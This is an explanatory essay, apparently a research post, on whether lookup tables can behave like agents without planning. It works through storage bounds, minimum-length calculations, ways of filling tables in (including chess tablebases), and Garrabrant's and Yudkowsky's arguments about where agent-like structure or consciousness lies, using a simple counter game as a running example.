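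Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold to find out how long such a table could keep going. He assumes one bit in every cube with sides of 10^-35 metres, a scale below which storing information would create a black hole. That gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume below 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits, which he raises to 10^200 to be safe. English text carries about one bit per character, because most characters are easy to guess from the ones before. The number of likely texts therefore doubles with each character and passes 10^200 after about 670 characters, which is roughly 140 words or less than a minute of speech.

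The result barely depends on how much the universe can store, because the length of the conversation grows only with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table could handle a conversation of about 800 words, which is still under five minutes. Shieber also disputes Block's remark about infinitely divisible matter. According to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is made of. This gives a limit of about 10^120 bits for the universe.

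In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, takes account of the time a signal needs to travel. A row stored on the far side of the galaxy is no use to a machine that has to answer this minute. The calculations for that paper, which use slightly different figures for the universe, give the longest test that a memorising machine could pass:

| Where the table is stored | Longest test |
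|---|---|
| The observable universe, at one bit per smallest cube | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times as old, at the same density | 37.2 seconds |
| Only the region from which a signal could arrive during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth, at the same density | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at the same density | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

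The third row no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. The last row uses a density that engineers might conceivably reach, and at that density the machine runs out of room after about nineteen words.

These numbers resolve half of Block's dilemma. A pure table can postpone the explosion for only about half a minute. But the numbers don't rule out his mixture of trees and conversational tricks, because a machine that uses tricks has not memorised everything. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and leaves open whether something else might pass the test without being intelligent.

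A table for a robot with senses would exceed a size limit even sooner if it had to cover every possible input. Block's film-camera eye with nine dots sends nine bits with each picture, so the number of possible series of pictures passes 10^200 at the 74th picture, after about three seconds of film. But a table that only has to work in the actual world can leave out histories that never occur there, and how many remain depends on how varied the world is. The table for the counter game needs 21 rows. So we can't say whether a limit on size rules out tables without knowing which environments the policy has to cope with.

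### A filter for policies

Dovetail calls the agent structure problem a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet defined its terms well enough to prove or disprove it. The group has sketched what a formal version might look like. It makes the environments and the limit on length explicit, and it works as a filter:

1. Choose a class of environments. In each one, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the action changes the state of the environment. All the environments share the same set of possible states, so that one can compare results between them.
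2. Run every policy in every environment for t steps, and give each policy a single score for how good the resulting states are across the whole class. An obvious choice is expected utility, which averages the value of the outcomes and gives more weight to the likelier environments.
3. Keep only the policies whose score is high enough.
4. Of these, keep only the policies whose description length is at most n bits.
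5. Ask how much agent-like structure the remaining policies must have, on a scale from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent.

The fourth step limits length because performance alone can never exclude tables. Every policy that passes the third step has a tabular version with exactly the same score. Under the limit, a table can pass only in compressed form, and whatever pattern makes the compression possible becomes part of the shorter policy's structure.

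If each observation and each action is a single bit, a limit of a million bits rules out a complete table for more than 18 steps. The table needs a one-bit entry for every possible history, and there are 2 + 4 + … + 2^t, or 2^(t+1) − 2, histories up to step t. A table for 18 steps therefore has 524,286 entries, and one for 19 steps has 1,048,574, which is over the limit.

If the class contains only a few environments, a table can last much longer. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces only one history of each length. For a thousand such environments, the table needs at most a thousand new rows per step, so a table with room for a million one-bit answers would last at least a thousand steps, ignoring the space needed to label the rows. An abridged table need not grow at all if the same few situations keep recurring, so the 21-row table could play the counter game for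 ever.

The last two steps also need care. n has to be at least the length of some genuine agent, because otherwise there may be no policy that fits and performs well. The required score can't increase without limit, because only finitely many things can happen in t steps, so eventually no policy would reach it. It is better to use the shortfall from ideal performance, δ, and make it smaller and smaller.

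Let ε(t, δ, n) be a bound on how far the surviving policies can be from full agent-like structure. Each policy of length at most n that comes within δ of ideal performance after t steps must then have a structure score of at least 1 − ε(t, δ, n). We could always satisfy this by setting ε to 1, which would mean that performance tells us nothing about structure. What we would like to show is that, for every fixed n large enough to allow an agent,

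ε(t, δ, n) → 0 as t → ∞ and δ → 0.

(Dovetail's notation has δ going to infinity, which would make sense if δ were a required score but not if it were a shortfall.) In words, the longer a policy of limited length goes on performing almost perfectly, the closer it must be to an agent. There may be no such limit, because the result might depend on whether t or δ changes faster, or because some policies might perform perfectly forever with no agent-like structure. Nobody can settle this without a definition of the structure score, and the proposal gives only its range.

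Another way to exclude tables is to test them in a larger class of environments. Any finite table lacks rows for some histories, so it may fail in some larger class, whereas an agent may be able to generalise. This test can be applied without knowing the length of the program. But it excludes a table only if the table is fixed before the environments are chosen, because otherwise somebody could build a table to cover them. Shieber's judge likewise has to choose the questions after the programmers have finished.

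Requiring robustness also fits Wentworth's standard for disproofs. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, he says he would not be surprised if some supposed counterexamples worked only under very specific conditions. One could then dismiss them as unlikely to arise spontaneously in a large system.

### The shortest possible table

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the minimum length of a program that contains a table of a given size. He counts a program as a table if it stores some representation of every input and output and searches the list for the right pair. The program still counts if it replaces each entry with a short codeword, since one could still point to the row for each input.

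Suppose that the table has M cells, half of them for inputs and half for outputs. Some strings may appear more than once, for example when several inputs have the same output. Let n_i be the number of cells that contain string i, so that the n_i add up to M, and let l_i be the length of its codeword in bits. The whole table then takes up

L = the sum of n_i × l_i.

Short codewords make L small, but they can't all be short. For the program to identify where one codeword ends and the next begins, the lengths l_i must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality: the sum of 2^(−l_i) is at most 1. A one-bit codeword adds 1/2 to this sum, a two-bit codeword adds 1/4, and so on, so shorter codewords leave less room for the others. In the shortest table the sum is exactly 1, because if it were less, some codeword could be shortened.

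Harwood finds the best way to spend it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed. At the minimum, each n_i is the same multiple of 2^(−l_i). The n_i add up to M and the terms 2^(−l_i) add up to 1, so the multiple must be M. Therefore 2^(−l_i) = n_i/M, which gives l_i = log2(M/n_i), and the minimum length is

L_min = the sum of n_i × log2(M/n_i).

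Strings that appear often get short codewords, and a string that appears once in a table of M cells gets log2(M) bits. The 21-row table for the counter game has 42 cells. The string "1" occurs in 12 of them, "2" and "3" in 6 each, and each of the other 18 strings in one. The total is 12 × log2(42/12) + 12 × log2(42/6) + 18 × log2(42), or about 152 bits.

If all the entries are different, every n_i is 1 and the formula becomes M × log2(M). Harwood imagines a sealed box containing a program of one million bits, which seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Setting M × log2(M) equal to 1,000,000 gives an M of about 62,700, or about 31,400 input-output pairs. If the box answers more than that many different inputs correctly, and all the entries differ, its program is too short to be a table.

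The bound leaves out the code that searches the list and the code that turns codewords back into the original strings, so a real table would usually be much longer than the bound. Harwood also considers a box that seems to add one to a number, tested on a hundred inputs that are each a billion bits long. Written out in full, the table would take at least 200 billion bits. The formula gives about 1,530 bits, because it doesn't count what a real table would need to recover those strings.

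In another way, the bound is too strict, because it assumes that the table stores its inputs. A complete table doesn't need to store them if its rows are in a fixed order, since the program can calculate from the input where to look. The counter-game table then needs only its 21 outputs, of which eleven are 1, five are 2 and five are 3, and the same formula gives about 31 bits instead of 152. With one-bit outputs, a program of a million bits could hold almost a million answers. Harwood's definition excludes such a table, but the table still contains an answer for each input and does no planning. The bound should therefore count only the outputs if the inputs might be easy to put in order.

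Commenters on the post raised the related problem of programs that mix calculation with look-up. A program might first do a simple calculation on the input, such as finding its remainder when divided by some number, and then look up the result in a small table. Harwood replies that such a program isn't just a table, because the calculation has captured something about the function. In the counter game, a program could divide the number of counters in the pile by four and look up the remainder in a four-row table. It would be odd to insist that this program is either a rule or a table. One commenter observed that almost all real programs mix calculation and look-up.

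Another commenter suggested counting the different outputs, since even a program that calculates where to look must store each output it looks up. Harwood agrees that no stronger test is reliable for ruling out tables anywhere in the program. But the test is weak for agents, because a robot that can only go forward, turn left, turn right or stop has four outputs however long it runs and however cleverly it behaves.

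Even the original bound rules out tables only when the task is large. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that when a function has only a few inputs, the table may be shorter than the program that computes it. This is probably true in the counter game. The table takes 31 bits and some code to read them, while the planner needs the rules of the game, a procedure for trying moves and a way to compare the results. If so, tightening a limit on length would exclude the planner before the table.

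### Short policies that do not plan

Suppose we have ruled out a table because the program in the box has correctly answered far more inputs than a table of its length could hold. Harwood points out that the program may still compute a different function from the one we had in mind, and the two may happen to agree on the inputs we tried. A more serious difficulty for the agent structure problem is that the program need not plan, even if it computes the function we had in mind for every input.

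The counter-game rule is shorter than the planner and never looks ahead, yet it plays perfectly from every winning position, however large the pile. The robot that follows the left-hand wall doesn't predict anything either, and it gets out of mazes of any size, as long as they have no loops.

These policies pass the length filter easily, because any n large enough to allow a genuine agent also allows every shorter policy. In the counter game, the rule's shortfall is zero from the first game onwards. If its structure score is near zero, as it should be, then ε cannot approach zero and the limit is false for this environment. Lowering n would not help, because it would exclude the planner before it excluded the rule.

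Programs that search can also be short. One of Harwood's commenters described a program that can check whether an answer is right but can't work one out, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. It needs only a loop and the code for checking. A simple planner works in much the same way, so it is short but slow. Description length doesn't include running time, so we can use it to distinguish a short program from a long table, but not a slow planner from a quick rule. If a policy also has to answer promptly, the planner is at a disadvantage.

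So the answer depends on the class of environments. The class must be varied enough that no short rule does well throughout it, but not so varied that no policy does. If it contained every conceivable world, all equally likely, no policy could do better than any other, because for each world in which an action turned out well after a given history, there would be another with the same history in which it turned out badly. Dovetail proposes giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, which would leave some regularities for a policy to exploit, but a short rule can exploit regularities too.

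Making the task harder does not always exclude the rule. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* is about systems that steer far-away parts of the world, and a rule can do this without planning when the route to the goal follows a simple pattern. With 1,000,001 counters, for example, the counter-game rule secures the last one with its first move.

With mazes, we could give the policy a map and deduct points for every wasted step. Following the wall would then no longer be good enough, because it leads the robot into dead ends. But a program could use the map to block off the dead ends one by one until only the way out remained. It would then walk the shortest route without having compared two routes, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had planned.

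The counter game becomes harder if the permitted moves vary. If players may take any number up to k, the rule needs only a small change, and the good piles to leave are the multiples of k + 1. But suppose the players learn at the start of each game which numbers they may take, and these can be 1 plus any selection of the numbers from 2 to 10. That makes 512 different games. When the permitted moves are 1, 3 and 4, the good piles to leave are those with a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. Other selections give other patterns, and no formula as simple as the original one obviously covers them all.

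A table for these games, with piles of up to 21 counters, would need 512 × 21 = 10,752 rows. A planner only needs to read which moves are allowed and work backwards from the empty pile, as Ferguson does, checking whether any move leaves the opponent in a losing position. These games are much closer to the class of environments that the conjecture requires, because a modest limit on length excludes the table, the original rule usually fails, and the planner succeeds in every game.

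A limit on size still would not prove that a successful short policy must plan, since a clever formula that nobody has thought of might work instead. To prove it, one would have to show that no policy of length n or less succeeds by such a shortcut, which is much harder than failing to find one. Some theorists have tried to prove a weaker conclusion, that good performance requires a world model rather than planning. Others have examined the insides of trained networks to see whether they contain planners or shortcuts.

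## How can such a table be filled in, and what does it cost?

Even a table small enough to store still has to be filled in. Several methods supply the entries without anyone having to think them up one at a time, which addresses Russell and Norvig's complaint that the designer of a table-driven agent has no guidance about what to write there. The methods differ a good deal in how much work they take and in what the builder has to know beforehand. The 21-row table for the counter game is small enough to try them all on.

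### Recording an agent's answers

If an agent that acts well already exists, the builder can copy it by presenting it with each history and writing down what it does, until every row has an entry. For the counter game this takes 21 runs, one for each pile. The builder never has to propose a move or predict its result, though the agent may do both on every run.

Filling in the table therefore takes the computation the agent needs for one answer, multiplied by the number of rows. If the agent is the planner that saves none of its results, the 21 runs go through the same 489,395 complete games as McDermott's rewriting. If the agent is the rule that takes n mod 4, the runs take 21 divisions, and no step compares one move with another.

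The builder also has to be able to reset the agent. An agent with a memory responds to everything it has observed, so each row needs a run in which the agent has received that row's history and nothing else. For the vacuum cleaner that runs for three percepts, a builder who restarts it for each of the 84 rows has to present 4 × 1 + 16 × 2 + 64 × 3 = 228 percepts. A builder who can save copies of the agent's state and continue from them has to present only 84. Neither method works on a living person, who would remember the earlier runs.

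*GAZP vs. GLUT* avoids this difficulty by starting from a computational specification of a brain, but notes that running it on every possible sequence of sense inputs would create an unimaginable number of people. Most of them would go mad, because their experiences would bear no relation to anything they did. The builder could spare them by skipping the sequences that the world never produces, but would need a model of the world to know which those are.

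### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction, Ferguson's method for solving the counter game, requires only the rules and a statement of which endings are good, so the builder doesn't need a player to copy. The builder starts with the smallest pile and works upwards, writing a move in each row and labelling the pile as a win or a loss for whoever faces it. The row for five, for example, gets a 1, because taking one counter leaves the opponent with four, which the builder has already labelled a loss. If a pile is a loss, the builder can write any legal move in its row.

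The first pile has one legal move to check, the second has two and each of the other 19 has three, which makes 1 + 2 + 57 = 60 checks. For each row, the builder proposes every legal move, predicts the pile it would leave and selects a move using the labels on those resulting piles. This is planning, but only one move deep, because the labels already contain the results of looking further.

Those labels let 60 checks replace 489,395 games. A planner that saved its results in the same way while choosing its first move would also need only 60 checks. Looking ahead from a pile of 21 leads through every smaller pile, so the planner would have built the whole table before making that move. If somebody then changed the rules so that taking the last counter loses, the builder would reverse the label on the empty pile and make another 60 checks.

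### Filling the rows at random

A builder who has no idea which moves are good can fill every row with a random legal move, test the table, and start again if it fails. A player can win from 16 of the 21 piles. The row for one counter is bound to be right, because there is only one legal move. The row for two counters is right half the time, and each of the other 14 is right a third of the time. The chance that all 16 are right is therefore

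1/2 × (1/3)^14 = 1/9,565,938,

so the builder should expect to go through 9,565,938 tables. With a pile of 42 counters, backward induction would need 123 checks instead of 60, while the expected number of random tables would rise to about 412 trillion.

The test must also be thorough, since a bad table may beat an opponent who happens to reply badly. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes such a test for a table of chess moves, which works backwards through the positions to verify that the stored moves force a win from all of them. A similar test for the counter game would check whether every reply to the stored move leads to a smaller pile from which the table also wins. The correct table takes all the counters from the first three winnable piles and leaves the opponent three possible replies in each of the other 13, so confirming it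 means checking 39 replies. That is about two thirds of the work of building the table by backward induction, although the test would reject most wrong tables after fewer checks.

This method proposes moves at random, and all the prediction and selection happens in the test. The number of draws needed depends heavily on how much the test reveals. Suppose the builder tests the rows one by one, from the smallest pile upwards, and redraws only the row that fails. The expected number of draws for the 16 winnable piles is then 1 + 2 + 14 × 3 = 45. The five losing piles would never pass, so the builder has to give up on them once every legal move has failed. The moves are as random as before, but the builder now keeps partial successes, as natural selection does when it produces an animal's fixed responses.

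### Learning by trial and error

Tabular Q-learning fills in a table through experience. For each action a in each state s, the table stores a number, Q(s, a), which estimates how well things will go if the learner takes that action and acts well afterwards. A state is whatever summary of its history the learner uses, such as the number of counters left. The counter game needs 60 numbers, one for each legal move from each pile, and they can all start at zero. After each action the learner observes a reward, r, and the next state, s′, and makes this change:

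Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and is zero if the game has ended. The term in brackets is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate. The learning rate, α, sets what fraction of that gap to close, and γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones.

Suppose that taking the last counter earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, with α = 1/2 and γ = 1. The first time the learner faces three counters and takes them all, Q(3, 3) rises from 0 to 1/2. In a later game it takes two from six, and the opponent takes one, leaving three. The best stored value for three counters is 1/2, so Q(6, 2) rises to 1/4 before the game has finished. Over many games both values approach 1 if the learner keeps making these moves against this opponent. Information spreads from the end of the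 game towards the beginning, as in backward induction, but the learner updates the values in whatever order the piles come up.

The learner needs no model of the world because the update uses only what has just happened and what the table already contains. It doesn't have to work out that taking two from six leaves four, or be told the rules. It does have to try things, and some of its actions must be random, because if it always took the action with the highest value, it might never discover a better one. It must make every move at least once to have evidence for all 60 numbers, and usually more often, because its early estimates rely on rows that are still wrong.

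The resulting table also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent who always takes one counter, a learner that takes three from five will win, because the opponent takes one of the remaining two and leaves the last for the learner. The learner may settle on taking three, which loses to any opponent who takes both remaining counters.

Q-learning does count as search, since it tries candidate moves and tests them by their actual results. But it isn't planning, because the learner doesn't predict where a move will lead. A Q-value predicts how well the game will go, but it can't be used to work out what will happen next. The learner also compares stored values to choose a move, which looks a little like a planner's final step. Once learning is over, the builder can remove that comparison by keeping only the best action in each row, which turns the 60 numbers into an ordinary 21-row table.

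Of these methods, only backward induction always requires an explicit world model, because it has to establish where a move leads before anyone makes it. A builder who generates tables at random can test them against a model or against real opponents. Q-learning requires only the world itself, provided that the learner can safely fail there repeatedly, which is easy in a game played with counters but not for a robot that might fall down the stairs. A builder who records an existing agent's responses can do without both the model and the world by feeding the agent every history in the table, including those that could never occur, although the agent may have a model of its own.

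### Chess endgames

People have built very large tables, called endgame tablebases, for the last phase of a chess game. Each covers the positions that can occur with a small number of pieces on the board, counting the two kings. The key is normally the position alone, regardless of how the players reached it.

The method, called retrograde analysis, adapts backward induction to a game without a natural order. Counters only ever decrease, so the builder can deal with the piles from smallest to largest. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so the program instead works outwards from checkmate:

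1. List every position with a given set of pieces, and mark as losses those in which the player to move is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. The positions without a mark are draws.

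Captures and pawn promotions lead from one table into others, which the builder must finish first. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from a free chess website, gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, which depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. If pawns could only become queens, that number would drop to eight. But some positions would then have the wrong result, because the right move is occasionally to promote to a lesser piece. Leaving out one kind of move can therefore cause errors in other rows of the table.

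Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed Syzygy, a free set of seven-piece tables, in 2018. The work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of memory, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. An earlier seven-piece set took six months on a supercomputer at Moscow State University and fills 140 terabytes, according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014), although revoof gives its size as 100 terabytes.

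| Pieces | Legal positions | Storage in Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | about 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | about 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | about 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) |

The seven-piece files use only about 0.35 bits per position because, like a counter-game table with its rows in order, they store no keys, and because their values are regular enough to compress well. Each extra piece still multiplies the storage by roughly a hundred.

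Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reported in February that Lichess had released a partial set, limited to positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. It holds about 500 trillion positions in 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). Lichess calculates that these are only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but cover about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Lichess describes the full set as "not on the horizon".

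In May 2026 de Man, who posts as syzygy, released a program that could in principle build all 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). By early June he had reported on three of them, each with at least four white knights. One took 5 hours and 40 minutes, but its identical pieces make it 48 times smaller than some of the others. Koistinen (2026), another programmer in the discussion, guessed that with 150 large hard drives the computation might finish in about three years. De Man thought this far too optimistic, and later estimated that a single machine like his would need "many decades".

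Whether a program can play from these tables by look-up alone depends on what they store. Chess tables usually store a position's result or the distance to a win, but not the best move. To choose a move, a program has to apply the rules to find each position it could reach next, look them all up and pick the best, so it still plans one move ahead. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) describes a tablebase for a traditional Chinese board game. This tablebase also stores the best move for each position, so a player could follow it by look-up alone. A chess tablebase could be converted in the same way, but it would need more storage.

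Such a table can pursue a goal over hundreds of moves. The partial eight-piece set includes a win that takes 584 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No program could look that far ahead during a game. A converted table would make the first of those moves without computing the second, because an exhaustive search had already evaluated every position along the way.

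### Paying in advance

Programmers often store answers to save time later. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a 10,000-entry table for multiplying numbers from 1 to 100. It says that storing answers makes sense when a program will use a function often and the function has few possible inputs, or when computing time is plentiful during preparation and scarce afterwards.

Let c be the work needed to compute one answer, H the number of rows in the table, and m the number of histories the system actually encounters. A planner does m × c work, all of it while acting. Recording the planner's answers in a table takes H × c work beforehand, after which each answer takes one look-up. A vacuum cleaner that runs for ten percepts encounters only ten of the 1,398,100 histories in its table, so building the table would be worth the work only if a great many cleaners were going to use it.

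In the counter game, the same exchange soon saves work. If the forgetful planner starts from 21 counters and its opponent always takes one, the planner looks through 295,649 complete games for each game it plays. Recording its answers for all 21 pile sizes means looking through 489,395, so the table has saved work by the end of the second game.

Connect Four is a more realistic case, with about 4.5 trillion positions. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, which took 47 hours on one processor core and produced 89.6 gigabytes of data. With this table, his search program confirms the fastest win from the empty board in 9.2 seconds instead of 128. At that rate, the table would save the 47 hours it took to compute after about 1,420 equally hard searches.

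Strong game programs have often used both methods. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, stored all five-piece endings and some six-piece ones, and looked ahead from other positions. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) calls its search during play "a version of numerical backward induction". So Deep Blue relied on similar calculations throughout, and its builders had completed some of them before the match. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes much of the strength of Chinook, a world champion checkers program, to its database of eight-piece endings.

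A builder can also save storage by leaving out positions that a good player never faces. Someone who opens the counter game from 21 and always plays correctly never faces a multiple of four, so 16 rows are enough. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) applies this idea to larger games by keeping only positions that can arise when at least one player always makes the best move. For Connect Four, the result was 9,074 times smaller than a full solution. For six-by-six Othello, it contained 97,252,321 positions, whereas an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

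The smaller table does not take proportionally less computation to build, because the builder has to find the best moves before knowing which positions to leave out. For Othello, Takizawa's program examined about 43 billion positions, or 442 for each one it kept, not counting the preliminary searches that suggested which move to try first. It needed the discarded positions only to establish that the stored moves and values are correct, so a program can play from the table without them.

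## Does search in the table's past rescue the claim?

Under the historical reading of the claim about agents, a table need not plan when it acts, as long as planning or search occurred somewhere in the processes that produced it. Takizawa's search through 43 billion Othello positions is an example.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

Dovetail says the agent structure problem became popular when Wentworth described his version and offered a bounty for progress on it, but Scott Garrabrant had already raised it in a short 2019 post. He asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, his term for agent-like structure. He thought this question wasn't well specified, and that it would be better to ask whether anyone could define the vague terms so that the claim would be true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly thought the answer was no, but he considered the attempt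 worthwhile because the claim would be very useful if true, and because trying to make it true might show what the terms ought to mean.

Garrabrant does not accept the look-up table as a direct counterexample, since the only way to produce a table that behaves like an agent might be to search for it with agent-like architecture. A short program could print every possible table, good and bad, but then somebody might need agent-like architecture to point to a good one. He therefore proposes a longer version of the conjecture. If you see that a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in at least one of these places:

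- the program itself;
- the causal history of the program;
- the process that brought the program to your attention.

Garrabrant hopes that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture in much the way that correlation implies causation. Coincidence aside, a correlation always has some causal explanation, though not always the obvious one. One thing may cause the other, both may have a common cause, or the way somebody chose the cases may have produced the correlation. For example, if a college admits only people who are good at music or sport, all of its students who are bad at music will be good at sport, even if the two talents are unrelated in the wider population.

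### What Rice's theorem forbids

One could make the conjecture true by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, but one would still have to show that some behaviour fits the definition. Garrabrant restates the problem as finding a class of agent-like architectures that one could specify equally well by what the programs do or by how their code looks. He notes that this seems to conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem.

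Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always determine correctly, given any program's code, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then plays the counter game by the rule n mod 4. Q plays perfectly from every winnable pile if P stops, but never makes a move if P runs forever. A procedure that could always determine from the code whether a program plays perfectly from every winnable pile could therefore determine whether P stops, so no such procedure exists.

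The theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so anyone can still check the 21-row table by hand. But it means that no mechanical inspection of code can pick out exactly the programs that behave like agents. A simpler difficulty is that a class defined by behaviour contains every program with that behaviour, so it contains the table as well as the planner.

Garrabrant thought the conjecture might have a chance if it were probabilistic and referred to the program's entire causal history. He doesn't explain this in detail, but both changes might help. A probabilistic claim can hold despite contrived exceptions like Q if such programs hardly ever turn up. A program's history includes facts that are not in its code, so two identical tables can have different pasts.

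### Following the improbability

*GAZP vs. GLUT* had made an argument of the same form about consciousness in 2008. Yudkowsky was responding to philosophers who used the giant look-up table as an example of something that behaves exactly like a person without being conscious. A body controlled by such a table would even write philosophy papers about consciousness, and he asks where those papers come from.

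Yudkowsky's method resembles a game that Richard Feynman's father played with Feynman as a child, in which they traced a toy's energy back to its source. The toy moves because somebody wound its spring, that person could wind it because they had eaten, and the food grew because the sun was shining. Yudkowsky traces improbability instead. Hardly any of the possible tables would behave like a person, so something should explain why the skull contains one that does.

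The obvious explanation for the table is that somebody computed it from a specification of a human brain, and Yudkowsky locates the consciousness in that computation. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because it transmits the words of the person at the other end.

The philosopher in the essay answers that a quantum device generated the table at random. On Yudkowsky's view of quantum mechanics, such a device produces every possible outcome in some branch of the universe, so this amounts to filling an enormous bin with every possible table. Something still has to pick out the right one. If it does so by design, Yudkowsky thinks it is probably conscious, and the table is still like a phone, with an extra step between speaker and listener.

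The philosopher now insists that the hand in the bin found the right table by pure chance. But nobody has actually reached into a bin. The table is special only because the philosopher has specified that it is, so tracing where it came from leads outside the thought experiment, to the philosopher and to the readers, who use their own brains to imagine what the table would reply.

We can measure the improbability in the counter game. There are 2,324,522,934 ways to fill in its 21 rows with legal moves, and 243 of the resulting tables win from every winnable pile, because the five losing rows can each contain any of three moves. That is one table in 9,565,938, or about 23 bits. Picking a winning table at random is about as unlikely as getting 23 heads in a row when tossing a coin.

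| How we came to have a perfect table | What accounts for the 23 bits |
|---|---|
| Somebody recorded the planner's moves | The planner's calculations |
| Somebody drew tables from the bin until one passed a test | The test |
| Somebody drew one table and was lucky | Nothing |
| Somebody asked us to suppose that the table is perfect | The person who asked |

The last row of this table shows a difference between consciousness and planning. A philosopher who proposes a thought experiment is conscious whatever the experiment is about, so Yudkowsky is bound to find consciousness in the table's past. But someone who knows none of a table's moves can still ask us to suppose that it plays perfectly. Only 243 of the tables fit that description, and nobody has searched for any of them. Someone has to do some work only if we want to know what the entry for 17 is.

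The number of bits also depends on which alternatives we consider. A commenter on *GAZP vs. GLUT* asked how one could play Yudkowsky's game with someone who had very different prior expectations. Suppose a builder considers only tables whose moves repeat every four rows. Three of the 18 legal tables of this kind are perfect, so a random choice succeeds one time in six, which is less than three bits. We would then want to know why the builder chose that restriction, since it accounts for the other 20 or so bits.

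### A table that nobody worked out

Somebody could produce a perfect table by luck, but Block denies that a lucky origin would make his machine any more intelligent. He also imagines a machine whose tape keeps growing as new strings of conversation come into existence by themselves. This machine could continue a conversation indefinitely without programmers, so he concludes that even an unlimited capacity for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence.

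Yudkowsky agrees about the lucky table. He thinks a table pulled out of the bin by chance would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One reader of *GAZP vs. GLUT* objected that consciousness would then seem to depend on how a thing was made, even when the results were physically identical. The objection has some force if the essay means that a table computed from a brain is itself conscious, but none if it means only that there was consciousness somewhere in the table's past. The objection doesn't apply to the historical reading either, since that is also a claim about the table's past.

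The lucky table refutes Garrabrant's conjecture as he words it, because he says there "must" be agent-like architecture somewhere. It doesn't refute the probabilistic version, and in the counter game we can calculate how strong that version is. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody worked out the entries correctly, and that otherwise somebody filled the rows at random. If we find that the table wins from all 16 winnable piles, the odds that somebody worked it out rise to about 9,600 to 1.

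Watching the table play a single game gives much less evidence. If it starts from 21 and its opponent always takes one counter, it makes six moves. A random table would get all six right one time in 729. With the same starting assumptions, the odds after six correct moves would still slightly favour a random table, at about 1.4 to 1. Seeing a few good moves therefore doesn't justify the conclusion that seeing all the rows could.

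Luck becomes a less credible explanation for a table's success as the table grows. A complete table for Yudkowsky's one-minute conversation needs a suitable last reply to each of about 8.7 × 10^292 sequences of remarks. Even if half of all possible replies were suitable, a randomly filled table would be as unlikely to succeed as a fair coin is to land heads 8.7 × 10^292 times in a row.

### A library of all tables

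Improbability matters less if every table exists. Someone responding to Yudkowsky suggested that the philosopher might be simulating so many universes that every possible table occurs in one of them. Some of those tables would then talk like people, even though nothing selected them.

Garrabrant's clause about attention applies here. If a building had a separate room for each of the 2,324,522,934 legal counter-game tables, a visitor who entered a room at random would still have only one chance in 9,565,938 of finding a perfect table. A guide who took visitors straight to the perfect tables would have to recognise them, or have a list from somebody who could. Giving the visitor a room number wouldn't avoid the problem, because a number that can identify any of the rooms needs about 31 bits, as much information as the table itself contains.

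In a harder version of the case, every room has an occupant who dies if the table ever loses from a winnable pile, and the opponents move at random. After enough games, only the occupants of the 243 good rooms will still be alive, each with a perfect table that nobody chose. A commenter on *GAZP vs. GLUT* makes a similar appeal to the anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find themselves where conditions allow them to exist. Another replies that finding the right table is far less likely than any physical chain of events. That would be a good answer if only one table were drawn, but not when every table exists. The survivors' tables have passed a very strict test, but the selection consisted only of the other occupants dying. Counting that as agent-like architecture would make the term very broad.

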